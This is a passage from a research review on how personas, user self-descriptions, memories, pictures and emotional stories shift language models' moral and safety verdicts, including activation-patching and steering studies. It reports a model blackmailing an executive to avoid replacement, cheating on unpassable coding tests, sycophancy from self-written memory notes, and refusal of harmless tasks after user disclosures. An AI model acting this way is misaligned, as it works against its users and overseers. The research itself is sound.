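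Ideology and personality had the largest effects. Libertarian-left personas blamed the author least and authoritarian-right personas blamed the author most. Older personas were slightly harsher than younger ones, and social class made no significant difference. GPT-4o's average was 2.86 without a persona and below the midpoint of 3 for every group of personas. Liu and colleagues conclude that personas changed the degree of blame but not its direction. The averages support this, but verdicts on individual dilemmas could still have crossed the midpoint in both directions.

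Many of these differences match findings about people, such as older adults' tendency to judge harmful accidents more severely. But the models could have learned the same patterns from descriptions of conservatives or the elderly, so the match doesn't show that they reason the way those people do.

A persona can also appear to work when it has changed nothing. In *ANIMASK* (2026), six models played characters in 40 stories, and the researchers removed the persona at each decision to see what the model would choose without it. In three out of four decisions, that choice already fit the persona. Without this baseline, a model whose choices never changed could appear to follow its persona most of the time.

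### What an unchanged accuracy can hide

Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues (2025), in *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation*, tested whether political personas change what a model labels as hateful. Six open models answered a political questionnaire as each of 200,000 personas. For each model, the team picked 100 extreme personas from each of four political groups (authoritarian left, authoritarian right, libertarian left and libertarian right). The models then labeled 10,000 short texts or 458 memes using these personas.

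Adding a persona hardly changed overall accuracy in most models. On the texts, Qwen2.5-32B's accuracy rose from 80.8 to 81.3 percent, and on the memes, Qwen2.5-VL-32B's fell from 72.1 to 71.0 percent. The exception was the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which fell from 63.8 to 57.3 percent and labelled very few memes hateful under any persona.

Although the averages were stable, the models flagged different items under different personas. Llama-3.1-70B labelled 31.5 percent of the texts hateful with authoritarian-right personas and 36.7 percent with libertarian-left ones, a difference of about 520 texts. The reported error rates imply that, with the libertarian-left personas, the model correctly flagged roughly 210 additional hateful texts and wrongly flagged roughly 310 additional harmless ones. These gains and losses largely cancelled out, so accuracy was only one percentage point lower with the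 libertarian-left personas.

The differences were larger on 688 posts that attacked political groups and that human annotators had labelled hateful. For this test the team compared economically left-wing and right-wing personas. The table shows the percentage of posts that two of the models flagged.

| Group attacked | Llama-3.1-70B, left persona | Llama-3.1-70B, right persona | Qwen2.5-32B, left persona | Qwen2.5-32B, right persona |
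|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | 70 | 51 | 54 | 37 |
| Left-wingers | 61 | 41 | 48 | 35 |
| Conservatives | 54 | 62 | 43 | 51 |
| Right-wingers | 63 | 76 | 44 | 50 |

Both models were more likely to flag an attack on the persona's own side. If half the posts attacked left-wingers and half attacked right-wingers, Llama-3.1-70B would flag 62 percent of them with left-wing personas and 59 percent with right-wing ones. The overall difference would be only about three points because the gaps for the two kinds of attack, 20 and 13 points, run in opposite directions and mostly cancel out. With the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, by contrast, left-wing personas flagged more attacks on every group than right-wing ones did.

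Agreement between personas followed the same pattern. On the political posts, pairs of Llama-3.1-70B personas from the same political group scored 0.58 on a chance-corrected measure of agreement, while pairs from different groups scored 0.41. On the general texts, the scores were 0.88 and 0.84. Random variation wouldn't make personas agree more with their political allies, because it would lower agreement for all pairs. However, Civelli and colleagues chose the most extreme personas available, so ordinary ones would probably differ less.

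An overall refusal rate can similarly hide opposite changes that offset each other. In *Persistent Personas?* (2025), models with an assigned persona at first answered more harmful requests than models without one, and refused more harmless ones. As conversations went on, the models with personas moved back towards their usual behaviour on harmful requests but refused harmless ones more often. However, *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) reports that the choice of model affected false refusals most, followed by the task and then the persona.

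### When the user describes herself

In an early experiment on descriptions of the user, Li, Chen and Saphra (2024, *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*) sent GPT-3.5 short introductions from imaginary users, followed by requests that the model refused only some of the time. It refused to argue for conservative positions 44 percent of the time when the user was conservative and 76 percent when the user was liberal. For liberal positions, the rates were 68 percent for conservative users and 40 percent for liberal users. With equal numbers of the two kinds of request, the overall refusal rates would be 56 percent for conservatives and 58 percent for liberals, so averaging again obscures almost all of the effect of the user's politics.

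GPT-3.5 also refused requests for dangerous or illegal information more often when the user was young, female or Asian American. It refused fans of the Los Angeles Chargers football team unusually often, and fans of teams with more conservative supporters received responses more like those given to declared conservatives (a correlation of 0.42).

Some of these differences may come from the wording of the introductions. ChatGPT wrote them all, only five for each identity, and two sets written for the same ethnic group could produce significantly different refusal rates on requests for dangerous information. Refusals of political requests didn't differ significantly between such sets, so the political findings are more reliable. *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024) found that Claude withheld information more often from users described as less educated.

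Yildirim (2026), in *Differential Harm Propensity in Personalized LLM Agents*, tested newer models with a better control. The models had to use software tools to carry out 176 multi-step tasks, in both harmful and harmless versions. The user gave no personal information in the first condition, claimed to be a project coordinator who liked films and travel in the second, and added "I have a mental health condition" to that description in the third.

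Claude Opus 4.5 refused 27.8 percent of the harmless tasks with no biography, 38.1 percent with a plain biography and 46.0 percent when a sentence mentioning mental health was added. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 19.3, 27.8 and 32.4 percent. More than half of the increase in both models came with the plain biography. The further effect of mentioning mental health was modest and often not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In a smaller test of three models, mentioning a physical disability or chronic illness didn't consistently have the same effect.

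Yildirim suggests that the models may treat the disclosure as a sign of vulnerability and become more careful. The disclosure could also trigger a safety rule tied to certain words, without any judgment about the user. In both cases, refusing a harmless task is a poor way to protect the user.

How a model learns about the user can also matter. In *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), Gemma-3-12B refused many more requests when users stated their racial identity than when their dialect implied it. If only the model's belief about the user's race mattered, the two should have had similar effects. But changing the dialect also changes the wording of the request, which could itself affect refusals.

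### The same act, rated for different professions

*User identity conditions moral wrongness ratings in non-reasoning large language models* (Fourie, Ray and Manicom, 2026) measured moral judgments rather than refusals. In each of 12,000 conversations, a user mentioned one of 20 professions and talked about the work in neutral terms for four messages. The user then asked GPT-4.1 mini or Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to rate, from 0 to 100, the wrongness of one general act, such as killing, cheating or breaking the law. The user never expressed a moral opinion.

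GPT-4.1 mini's average rating for breaking the law varied by up to 36.2 points depending on the user's profession, and its average for depriving someone of pleasure varied by up to 36.8. Gemini's largest range was 21.7 points. Its ratings for killing averaged 99.5 and hardly changed, which fits the pattern of clear cases being more stable than debatable ones. GPT-4.1 mini rated breaking the law as worse than killing, especially when the user was a judge, a debt collector or someone in a similar role.

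The differences between professions are unlikely to be noise, because each combination of profession and act had 30 conversations. For GPT-4.1 mini, the profession accounted for 62 percent of the variation in ratings of breaking the law. But the experiment had no condition without a profession, because the models tended to assume one anyway. It therefore can't show which professions changed the model's usual ratings, only how much the ratings differed between professions.

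The ratings often shifted in a direction that suited the job. GPT-4.1 mini gave casino pit bosses its harshest rating for cheating, and community organisers received lenient ratings for breaking the law. The models may have adjusted their ratings to what such a user would think, or they may have treated the user as the person committing the act. In the second case, a judge's profession would be relevant, because a judge who breaks the law also betrays her office. Semantic leakage is also possible, because four messages about casino work could affect the next answer regardless of who did the work. Having the user describe a neighbour's job instead of her own would help separate these explanations.

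### Memory and user profiles

Many chatbots now keep information about users between conversations, so a user's identity can affect an answer even if she doesn't mention it in the current conversation. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) collected two weeks of real chats from 38 people. They gave models personal dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole" along with either the chats or a short profile based on them, and measured how often the replies avoided saying that the user had done wrong.

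The profiles increased this kind of agreement by 45 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33 percent in Claude Sonnet 4 and 16 percent in GPT-4.1 Mini. GPT-5.1 showed no significant change. Artificial conversations unrelated to the user also increased agreement, by 15 percent in Llama 4 Scout and 9 percent in Gemini 2.5 Pro. So some of the effect comes from having any earlier conversation in the input, though in Gemini most of it seems to depend on information about the user.

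Stored memories about a user can also make models less cautious, the opposite of what Yildirim found with biographies. In *When Personalization Legitimizes Risks*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave models harmless memories of a user's daily life, then harmful requests. GPT-4o gave harmful answers 14.5 percent of the time without memories and 25 to 29 percent with them, depending on the memory software. When the team added memories about one theme, such as money trouble, harmful answers increased mainly for requests on a related subject. Longer input alone wouldn't produce that pattern. The pattern suggests that related memories lead a model to treat a request as innocent, whereas a mention of mental illness may lead it to treat the user as vulnerable.

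In *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that such assumptions affect refusals. They altered small open models' internal representations of the user's intent, and refusals changed even though the request stayed the same.

Memory notes can also mix descriptions of a user with instructions to the model. In *The Memory Trap*, Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues (2026) had Claude models write notes for future use after a user had shared a painful event and asked for kindness. About 48 percent of these notes contained an unrequested rule for evaluating the user's work. In later sessions, Claude Sonnet 5 preferred the user's poem to a better one 84 percent of the time with the notes and 52.5 percent without them.

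Notes written after a user complained about uncritical feedback had the reverse effect. Claude Fable 5 found flaws in 54 percent of sound arguments with the notes, compared with at most 4 percent without them. These judgments were of poems and arguments rather than conduct, but a note that a user needs reassurance could plausibly soften a moral judgment of her too. A model that followed such a note would be obeying an instruction it had written itself after drawing too broad a conclusion about the user.

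## Measurements inside models

Varying a model's input and recording its answer can show that a photograph or a persona changes the verdict, but not how. Researchers with access to a model's internals, because they run an open model or work for the company that built it, can also record and alter its activations partway through the computation. This lets them find where a harm assessment forms and test what it depends on.

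### Reading and altering activations

A language model processes its input in a stack of several dozen layers. After each layer, every token has a hidden state, a list of thousands of numbers. The next layer updates these states, partly through attention, which lets each token draw on information from earlier tokens. The model predicts the first word of its reply from the hidden state of the last input token, so anything that affects a one-word verdict has to reach that state.

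A linear probe is a simple formula that predicts a property of the input, such as whether a request is unsafe, from a model's hidden state. It multiplies each number in the state by a weight, adds up the results and compares the total with a threshold. Suppose a state had only two numbers, which averaged (1, 4) for safe requests and (3, 4) for unsafe ones. A probe could give the second number a weight of zero and label a request unsafe whenever the first is above 2. Researchers choose the weights using some examples and test the probe on others. If it predicts the property well on those, the state contains the information, but the model may not use it.

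Copying activations from one run into another, or activation patching, tests whether the model does use them. A researcher runs the model on a safe input and an unsafe one, copies a hidden state from the safe run into the same place in the unsafe run, and lets the model finish. The result is the share of the safe verdict that returns:

recovery = (P after copying − P unsafe) / (P safe − P unsafe)

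Each P is the probability that the model answers "safe". If P is 0.90 for the safe input and 0.10 for the unsafe input, and copying raises P for the unsafe input to 0.70, the recovery is (0.70 − 0.10) / (0.90 − 0.10), or 75 percent.

Researchers can also add or remove a direction, a pattern of change across all the numbers in a state. They usually find one by subtracting the average state for one kind of input from the average for another. In the two-number example, the direction from safe to unsafe is (2, 0). Adding it to the state of a safe request, which researchers call steering, makes that state resemble an unsafe one. Removing the direction gives every state the same first number and leaves the second unchanged, so the model loses the information in the first number. Any large change can disrupt a model, so a good experiment compares the effect with that of random directions.

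### From evidence to verdict

*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) uses these methods to trace a harm assessment through vision-language models. The study uses 117 pairs of inputs, each input combining a picture with a request. Every picture and every request is harmless on its own, but in each pair one combination is dangerous.

- In the 57 text pairs, the picture stays the same and one word of the request changes. With a photograph of a railing at a cliff edge, it is safe to stand "behind" the railing but not "beyond" it.
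- In the 60 image pairs, the request stays the same and one small region of the picture changes. A traffic light turns red, for example, or a detergent pod appears on a child's saucer.

These pairs reverse the invariance test, because the change is relevant and the verdict should change with it. The altered region covered a median of 2.65 percent of the picture, and every pixel outside it stayed the same, so the team could attribute any difference between the two runs to the hazard.

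The models had to answer "Yes" if the combination was safe and "No" if it wasn't. The team traced the pairs that each model judged correctly and found the same three stages in Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B:

1. In early layers, the evidence itself carries the verdict. Copying the state of the changed word restored almost all of the safe verdict. Copying the changed image region restored 34 to 57 percent, compared with at most 2 percent for the same number of random visual tokens.
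2. In middle layers, the text after the evidence carries it. The words after the picture are the same in both runs, so their states can differ only because they have drawn on the picture. Copying them restored up to 59 to 94 percent of the verdict in image pairs, depending on the model.
3. In later layers, the final token carries it. Copying its state restored 1 to 3 percent of the verdict before a certain layer and 91 to 96 percent from that layer on. The switch came 54 to 70 percent of the way through the model, and within one layer of the same place for text and image pairs.

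The team then blocked attention between chosen positions. When the final token could not attend directly to the picture, at least 92 percent of the difference between the safe and unsafe verdicts remained. When the text after the picture could not attend to it, only 24 to 56 percent remained. The final token therefore receives information about the hazard mostly through the text that follows the picture.

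### One direction for words and pictures

At the layer where the final token starts to determine the verdict, the team calculated a verdict direction by subtracting the average state for unsafe inputs from the average for safe ones. Adding this direction to an unsafe input restored the safe verdict, while random directions of the same size restored at most 5 percent of it. Removing the verdict direction left at most 28 percent of the difference between the two verdicts.

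The direction is nearly the same for words and pictures. A direction calculated only from image pairs changed the verdicts on text pairs, and one calculated only from text pairs changed the verdicts on image pairs. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.92, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. Directions calculated from two random halves of the same set of pairs were only slightly more similar, at 0.92 to 0.97.

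A direction like this could represent the word "Yes" rather than safety, so the team reversed the instruction to make "Yes" mean unsafe. Adding the original direction still moved the verdict towards safe, which was now "No", in all 65 pairs tested with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and 45 of 47 with Gemma-3-12B. InternVL3-8B could not follow the reversed instruction well enough to test. The direction also changed verdicts on Zhou and colleagues' situational-safety benchmark, in which the pictures are not edited copies of each other. Two newer models, Gemma-4-26B and Muse-Glimmer-30B, had the same three stages and a shared direction.

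If images and text share a direction in a model's internal state, an unrelated photograph that moves the state slightly along that direction could change the model's verdict on a written request. As with changes in wording, verdicts on close cases would be the most likely to change.

But Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues changed only relevant details, so they did not test whether an unrelated photograph moves a model's internal state along this direction. They had also told the models to act as safety classifiers. In ordinary replies, pushing the state towards "unsafe" had a smaller effect, raising the share of answers that warned of a risk from 42–53 percent to 60–82 percent. The direction also concerns danger rather than right and wrong.

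### Hazards that models see and miss

Often, relevant evidence instead has no effect on the verdict. For each image pair, the team also asked a simple question about the changed detail, such as whether the traffic light is red.

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image pairs with both safety verdicts correct (of 60) | 28 | 15 | 23 |
| Image pairs with both plain questions correct (of 60) | 51 | 48 | 48 |
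| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard seen | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe images judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

In 61 of the 78 cases where a model judged an unsafe image safe, it correctly answered the plain question about that image. A model that tended to answer "yes" could do this without using the image, but in 54 of the 78 cases, more than two-thirds, the model also answered correctly for the safe image.

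A direct question also directs the model to the detail, so a correct answer doesn't prove that the model had registered the hazard while judging safety. The activations are better evidence. In the missed cases, the states of the altered image region reflected the hazard as strongly as in correctly judged pairs. The states of the text after the picture shifted only 9 to 20 percent as far as in correctly judged pairs when the question was about safety, but 75 to 85 percent as far when it was about the detail itself. The model had therefore represented the hazard in the picture, but little of that information reached the text that the final token draws on. Strengthening this transfer recovered about half of the missed hazards, which is causal evidence for this explanation.

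In *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Xiao, Cui and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in written replies. They read 200 unsafe replies from Qwen3-VL-8B and found that 63 percent engaged with the risky content but missed what it meant for safety. One user asked about swapping the parts of a "mechanical item" and attached a photograph of a gun. The reply identified the item as a firearm but still gave general advice.

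Xiao's team also measured attention in the layers most involved in refusal. Harmful words received 16.2 percent of the attention to text, while harmful parts of pictures received 3.0 percent of the attention to images. These figures are hard to compare because a picture has hundreds of tokens and a request may have a dozen, so each visual token would get a smaller share anyway. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues allowed for this by dividing the attention to the altered region by its share of the picture, and still found less attention to missed hazards than to detected ones.

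### Whether adding a picture makes a request look safer

Models may miss some hazards simply because the input includes a picture. Zou, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Rectifying Safety Perception Distortion in VLMs*, studied this in two older models, LLaVA-1.5-7B and MiniGPT-4-7B. They took harmful and harmless requests, each with a related picture, and made text-only versions by replacing the pictures with captions.

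A probe distinguished harmful from harmless requests with about 90 percent accuracy on text inputs, but only about 65 percent on inputs with pictures. The text probe labelled about 70 percent of the harmful requests with pictures as safe. The researchers conclude that adding a picture moves activations towards "safe". Consistent with this, the models complied most with the sets of harmful requests whose activations moved furthest in that direction.

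The probe result may arise because pictures move hidden states into a region not covered by the text probe's training data. A straight boundary extended into that region can put nearly everything there on one side, whatever the requests are about. The models may also recognise harmful content more easily in the words of a caption than in a picture. Zou's team found that undoing the shift made the models safer, so the shift probably matters. But they compared pictures with descriptions of those pictures, and an unrelated photograph might have a different effect.

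Newer models can shift in the opposite direction. In *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety*, D'Incà, Sebe and Mancini (2026) calculated a refusal direction from text alone. They subtracted a model's average state for harmless requests it answered from its average state for harmful requests it refused. In Gemma-3-4B, safe and unsafe pictures both produced states that pointed strongly towards refusal. The direction also barely separated safe from unsafe pictures in Qwen3-VL-8B and InternVL3.5-8B.

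The team then gave the models plain images in random colours, averaged the resulting states and subtracted that average from the states for real pictures. After the subtraction, the states for unsafe pictures lay towards refusal and those for safe pictures towards acceptance. A refusal direction learned from text therefore carries over to images, but the effect of including any image can hide this. The coloured images serve as a control, like a neutral photograph in a behavioural experiment.

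Both teams derived their directions similarly from harmful and harmless text, so their definitions are unlikely to explain the conflict. However, they used different models and tasks. Zou's team paired pictures with requests for help, while D'Incà's paired them with a request for a caption. The effect of merely adding a picture probably varies between models, as it did in the refusal experiment by Li and colleagues.

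### Neurons for harmful text and harmful pictures

Li and colleagues also searched the same ten models for the neurons behind those refusals. A neuron here is a single number in a layer's computation. They set each candidate neuron to its average value for harmless requests and checked whether refusal was then less likely than when they did the same to control neurons.

For harmful text, the researchers found between 48 and 130 such neurons per model, with an average of 88, or about 0.01 percent of all neurons. For harmful pictures shown with a neutral question, they found between zero and nine. Silencing the text neurons lowered refusals of harmful requests by an average of 43 percentage points, while silencing the visual neurons changed refusals by about one point.

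The models' response to harmful pictures depends partly on the text neurons, which the team had found using text alone. When the models received a harmful picture with a neutral question, silencing these neurons lowered refusals by 20 points on average. But the effect on harmful requests varied from 8 to 87 points between models. In some models, silencing the neurons mainly removed stock phrases such as "I cannot" rather than the decision to refuse.

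The team also removed whole directions and concluded that refusal of harmful text depends on about five, while refusal of harmful pictures is spread over at least fifty. The second figure is doubtful. In Qwen2.5-VL-7B, removing one visual direction lowered refusals of harmful pictures by 30 points and removing fifty lowered them by 53, but removing the same numbers of random directions lowered them by 5 and 25 points. Subtracting these leaves 25 points for one visual direction and 28 for fifty. Nearly all the extra drop from removing fifty came from general disruption, so the results for this model are almost as consistent with one important visual direction as with fifty.

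The neuron counts are stronger evidence of a difference between text and pictures. They don't rule out the single verdict direction that Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found, because a direction can combine small contributions from thousands of neurons. The tasks also differed. Li's models had to recognise a harmful picture without being prompted to consider safety, whereas Dehghan Tarzjani's were explicitly told to judge it.

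### Emotion representations in Claude

An emotional story could affect a model's verdict through the model's representations of emotion. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied these representations in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. They had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words, without using the word. They then averaged the activations for each emotion, subtracted the average across all emotions and removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. They call the resulting direction for each word an emotion vector.

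The vectors respond to the meaning of a message as well as to its emotional words. When a user said he felt great after taking Tylenol, the "terrified" vector was more active if the dose was 8,000 mg than if it was 1,000 mg. The vectors' main axis runs from unpleasant to pleasant emotions and has a correlation of 0.81 with people's ratings of the same words. Sofroniew's team don't find this surprising, since a much simpler analysis of emotion words might give a similar result.

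Adding or subtracting the vectors changed the model's behavior. In one test, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played a company's email assistant and learned that another system would soon replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It resorted to blackmail in 22 percent of runs. Adding a small amount of the "desperate" vector raised this to 72 percent, and adding "calm" lowered it to zero. In programming tasks with tests that no honest solution could pass, the model cheated about 5 percent of the time when the team strongly subtracted "desperate" and about 70 percent when they strongly added it. Adding "happy", "loving" or "calm" made the model agree too readily with users' implausible claims, and subtracting them made it harsher.

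These effects depended on more than whether an emotion was pleasant, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail. The "desperate" vector could make the model cheat without any sign of emotion in its writing, so a calm reply is weak evidence that emotional context had no influence.

One of the team's examples closely resembles a moral distractor. A user says her marriage has been "really hard" lately in one version and "really good" in the other, then describes an anniversary party in the same words. In later layers, the "happy" vector differed between the two versions even during the identical description, and the difference was large just before the reply. An emotional opening can change how a model represents the text that follows. That change is appropriate in this example because a struggling couple may need different advice. The team did not test an opening that was irrelevant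 to the question.

The results don't show that Claude feels anything. The vectors were derived from stories about invented characters, and they activate in much the same way whether the emotion belongs to the user, a fictional character or the assistant. A novelist can likewise use the concept of desperation to write a desperate character without being desperate. The vectors mostly track the emotion relevant to the next few words. The team looked for a lasting emotional state, like a person's mood, and found no convincing evidence of one, though their methods could have missed it.

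*Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) likewise treats the findings as evidence of emotion concepts rather than complete artificial emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues call these concepts' influence on behaviour "functional emotions" and leave open whether a model could have experiences.

### Which steps have causal evidence

Tak and colleagues came closer to testing the link with moral judgment, since blackmail and cheating are the model's own actions rather than its judgments of someone else's. They told models to simulate emotions, and also added emotion directions to the activations of Qwen3-4B. Adding disgust or anger made the model condemn wrongdoing more and punish it more severely. Its written reasoning also took on an emotional tone, whereas the reasoning stayed calm when models were told to simulate an emotion.

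Across the study's tasks, adding directions had smaller and less reliable effects than giving instructions, but the effects were more like those in people. For instance, adding the fear direction made the model gamble less, but its choices still depended on the expected payoff.

The table sets out the steps by which an irrelevant emotional story might change a moral verdict.

| Step | Evidence | Status |
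|---|---|---|
| The story changes the verdict | Shaw and colleagues changed only the story | Tested causally |
| An emotional opening changes emotion representations during later text | Sofroniew and colleagues changed one word of the opening | Tested causally, but the opening was relevant |
| Emotion representations change moral verdicts | Tak and colleagues added emotion directions | Tested causally in one small model |
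| A single direction sets the verdict | Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues added and removed it | Tested causally for harm, not for moral judgment |
| The story changes the verdict by changing emotion representations | None | Conjecture |

Evidence for the earlier steps doesn't establish the last one. A disgusting story could activate a representation of disgust and also make the verdict harsher for an unrelated reason. Studies that record only the input and the answer can't show whether the representation caused the harsher verdict. Saim and Jiang, for example, found that emotion words could reverse a model's ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims in up to 20 percent of cases, but they did not examine activations.

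A researcher could test this directly by giving an open model the bicycle theft after a neutral story and again after a disgusting one. The researcher would measure how much the disgusting story increases the model's representation of disgust while it processes the theft, then remove only that increase. If the verdict then matched the one given after the neutral story, the representation of disgust would be responsible for the harsher verdict. If the verdict stayed harsh, the story must be affecting it in some other way, perhaps by making it unclear which text the model should judge.

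## How far the human and model findings are alike

Shaw and colleagues took their hypotheses from psychology. They cite one experiment in which pleasant smells made people in a shopping mall more helpful, and another in which lawnmower noise made people less helpful. They expected unpleasant stories to make models choose worse actions and judge other people more harshly, and pleasant stories to do the opposite. Their results resemble the early human findings in direction, but it is harder to establish whether the effects are similar in size, grow stronger under the same conditions, or have the same cause.

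### Direction

On Norm Bank, all four models judged more harshly after unpleasant stories than after neutral ones, as the early disgust experiments reported for people. After pleasant stories, all four were 4 to 14 percentage points less likely to answer "wrong" than after neutral ones, which resembles the finding that people were more permissive after a comedy clip. The match was weaker elsewhere, since pleasant stories hardly changed clear-cut choices and the effects on Reddit posts had no consistent direction.

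If a model's judgments shift in the same direction as people's, that is modest evidence that the two are alike. A story can only make judgments harsher or more lenient, so a single model would match the predicted direction half the time by chance. A match across four models is more convincing, but the models learned from largely the same text, so they aren't four independent tests.

### Why the sizes don't compare directly

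Cohen's d divides a difference by the spread among people. A model that answers one question many times is still a single respondent, and the spread in its answers comes from random word choice, which the experimenter controls through the temperature setting. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a story raises a model's probability of answering "wrong" from 45 to 55 percent. If these were the shares of people answering "wrong" in two groups, d would be about 0.25, assuming people's underlying judgments are normally distributed. At a temperature of 0.4, the same story raises the model's probability from 38 to 62 percent, a d of about 0.6. At a temperature of zero, the model goes from never answering "wrong" to always doing so, and d has no finite value.

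*Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) questions whether models reproduce the variability and inconsistency of human decisions at all. If their answers vary less than people's, the same average change gives a larger d.

Points on the rating scale are a better unit for comparing the findings. In the large bitter-drink replication, bitters raised wrongness ratings by about 2 percent of the scale compared with water. In Saim and Jiang's experiment, negative emotions lowered GPT-5.1's ratings by 4 percent of the scale and Qwen3-8B's by 19 percent. But the ratings were still of different acts, and drinking something bitter is very different from reading that the person acting felt angry.

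Using the same statistic for people and models doesn't solve that problem either. *The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) tested eight models on mortgage applications, grade appeals and emergency-room priorities, all with explicit rules. In one case, the applicant had a credit score of 672 and the rule required 680. The models also read either a story of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. Approval rates differed by 0.1 percentage points between the two conditions, which gives a Cohen's h (a counterpart of d for proportions) of 0.003. Chun and Elkins compare this with values of 0.3 to 0.8 in people and conclude that the models' effect is about a hundred times smaller.

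The human figures come from other tasks, including experiments in which jurors had to disregard inadmissible evidence. An inadmissible confession is still a reason to think someone guilty, whereas hardship has no bearing on whether a credit score of 672 meets a minimum of 680, so people applying the credit rule might ignore the hardship story too. The models' result is informative even without a human comparison, because they did respond when the facts changed, and in the financial and medical cases they gave the right new decision 97 to 100 percent of the time.

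### What a fair comparison needs

To compare the findings directly, people and models would have to judge the same cases after the same distractors. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* comes close to matching the cases, since its researchers gave ChatGPT and Sonnet the exact wording, options and rating scales that people had received in earlier studies. The distractors are harder to match. *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)* (2026) describes rerunning a human study on AI as translation between different kinds of subject, and a bad smell has no obvious translation for a model that takes only text.

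Shaw's team tested no people, so nobody knows whether the story about the drunk man at the station would affect human readers' verdicts. Researchers could give people and models Shaw's unpleasant and neutral stories, followed by the same Norm Bank situations, and record how often each group answers "wrong" to each situation. The experiment would need many people, because an effect of d = 0.1 would raise the share who answer "wrong" only from 50 to 54 percent.

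### Conditions that strengthen the effect

The human and model findings agree more on the direction of the effect than on the conditions that strengthen it. In the studies Landy and Goodwin collected, disgust had less effect when people imagined or remembered its source than when they saw it. Reading a story is closest to imagining, so stories should affect people less than pictures do, but they affected Shaw's models more. The two human averages are too uncertain to support a strong conclusion from this difference.

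Models' answers also shifted more when a case was ambiguous. The closest claim about people is that disgust affects judgments of neutral acts more than of other acts, but that claim failed a direct test. Tak's prompts had strong effects on models even though they named the emotion, which should weaken misattribution in people. However, the prompts also told the models to simulate the emotion.

### Cause

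According to the theory about people, irrelevant context affects their judgment when they mistake a feeling it causes for a reaction to the case. Representations of emotion can change a model's verdicts, but no experiment has shown that an irrelevant story changes verdicts through those representations. Similar effects in people and models could therefore have quite different causes.

### An effect that people barely show

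Although the units differ, GPT-4.1's sharp rise in "wrong" verdicts on Norm Bank looks much more like the original bitter-drink result than like the small effect in the replication.

There are three main explanations for why irrelevant context shifts models' judgments. Models may have learned from text how people supposedly behave. Emotional wording may affect any answer, not just moral judgments. Or the shifts may come from how researchers measure answers, especially in small models.

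### Learned psychology

Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) point out in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers* that models tend to reproduce the most common patterns of word use in their training text. Stories about bad-tempered judges are far more common than papers reporting that disgust has almost no effect on moral judgment, so a model trained on both could easily reproduce the popular belief that mood sways judgment.

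In the largest rerun of psychology experiments, *Can AI Replace Human Subjects?*, Cui, Li and Zhou (2024) gave GPT-4 the materials from 154 experiments. GPT-4 reproduced 76 percent of the significant main effects, and its effects were on average 1.43 times as large as in people. It also showed a significant effect in 71.6 percent of the cases where the original researchers had found none. This gives some support to the idea that GPT-4 often responds as the hypothesis predicts, whether or not people do.

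That 71.6 percent could have other explanations. Some of the original studies may have missed real effects. More importantly, GPT-4's repeated answers come from one model, not from different people. Almost any change to a prompt alters a model's answer probabilities a little, and with enough answers even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Cui and colleagues also excluded experiments that primed emotions, so their sample contains nothing like the bitter-drink study. Findings on socially sensitive topics, including moral judgment, were less likely to replicate than others.

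Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, made a fairer comparison by giving moral dilemmas to both people and models. Their first study used 22 dilemmas and a representative sample of 285 Americans. People tend to prefer harm from doing nothing to harm from acting, and the models had this preference more strongly. The models could have learned this tendency from people and exaggerated it. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was worded, which can't be explained the same way because people didn't do this.

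Whatever models have learned about people is also imprecise. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models' answers diverged from people's when small changes in wording greatly changed the meaning. This happened even with Centaur, a model trained on responses from psychology experiments.

A more direct test would be to have a model predict how much each of Shaw's stories would change a person's verdict. If learned psychology explains the results, the stories with the largest predicted effects on people should also change the model's own verdicts the most.

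### Leakage

With leakage, a story's gloomy tone would itself make negative answers more likely, without the model needing any belief about how moods affect judgment. *Patterns of Priming in Production* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models are at least as susceptible as people to priming by words and their meanings. In people, priming means one word makes a related word easier to recognize or produce, as "doctor" does for "nurse".

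The mortgage results fit leakage, because tone might affect a vague judgment such as "wrong" without changing a comparison of two numbers. But they fit learned psychology equally well, since people generally expect a loan officer to follow the rules despite a sad story. Rewriting the stories to be about a stranger could distinguish the two explanations, because the effect should persist only if leakage causes it.

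### Artefacts of measurement

Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, provide the best tool for testing the third explanation. They separate what a respondent thinks from a tendency to use one end of the scale, writing each response as

x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

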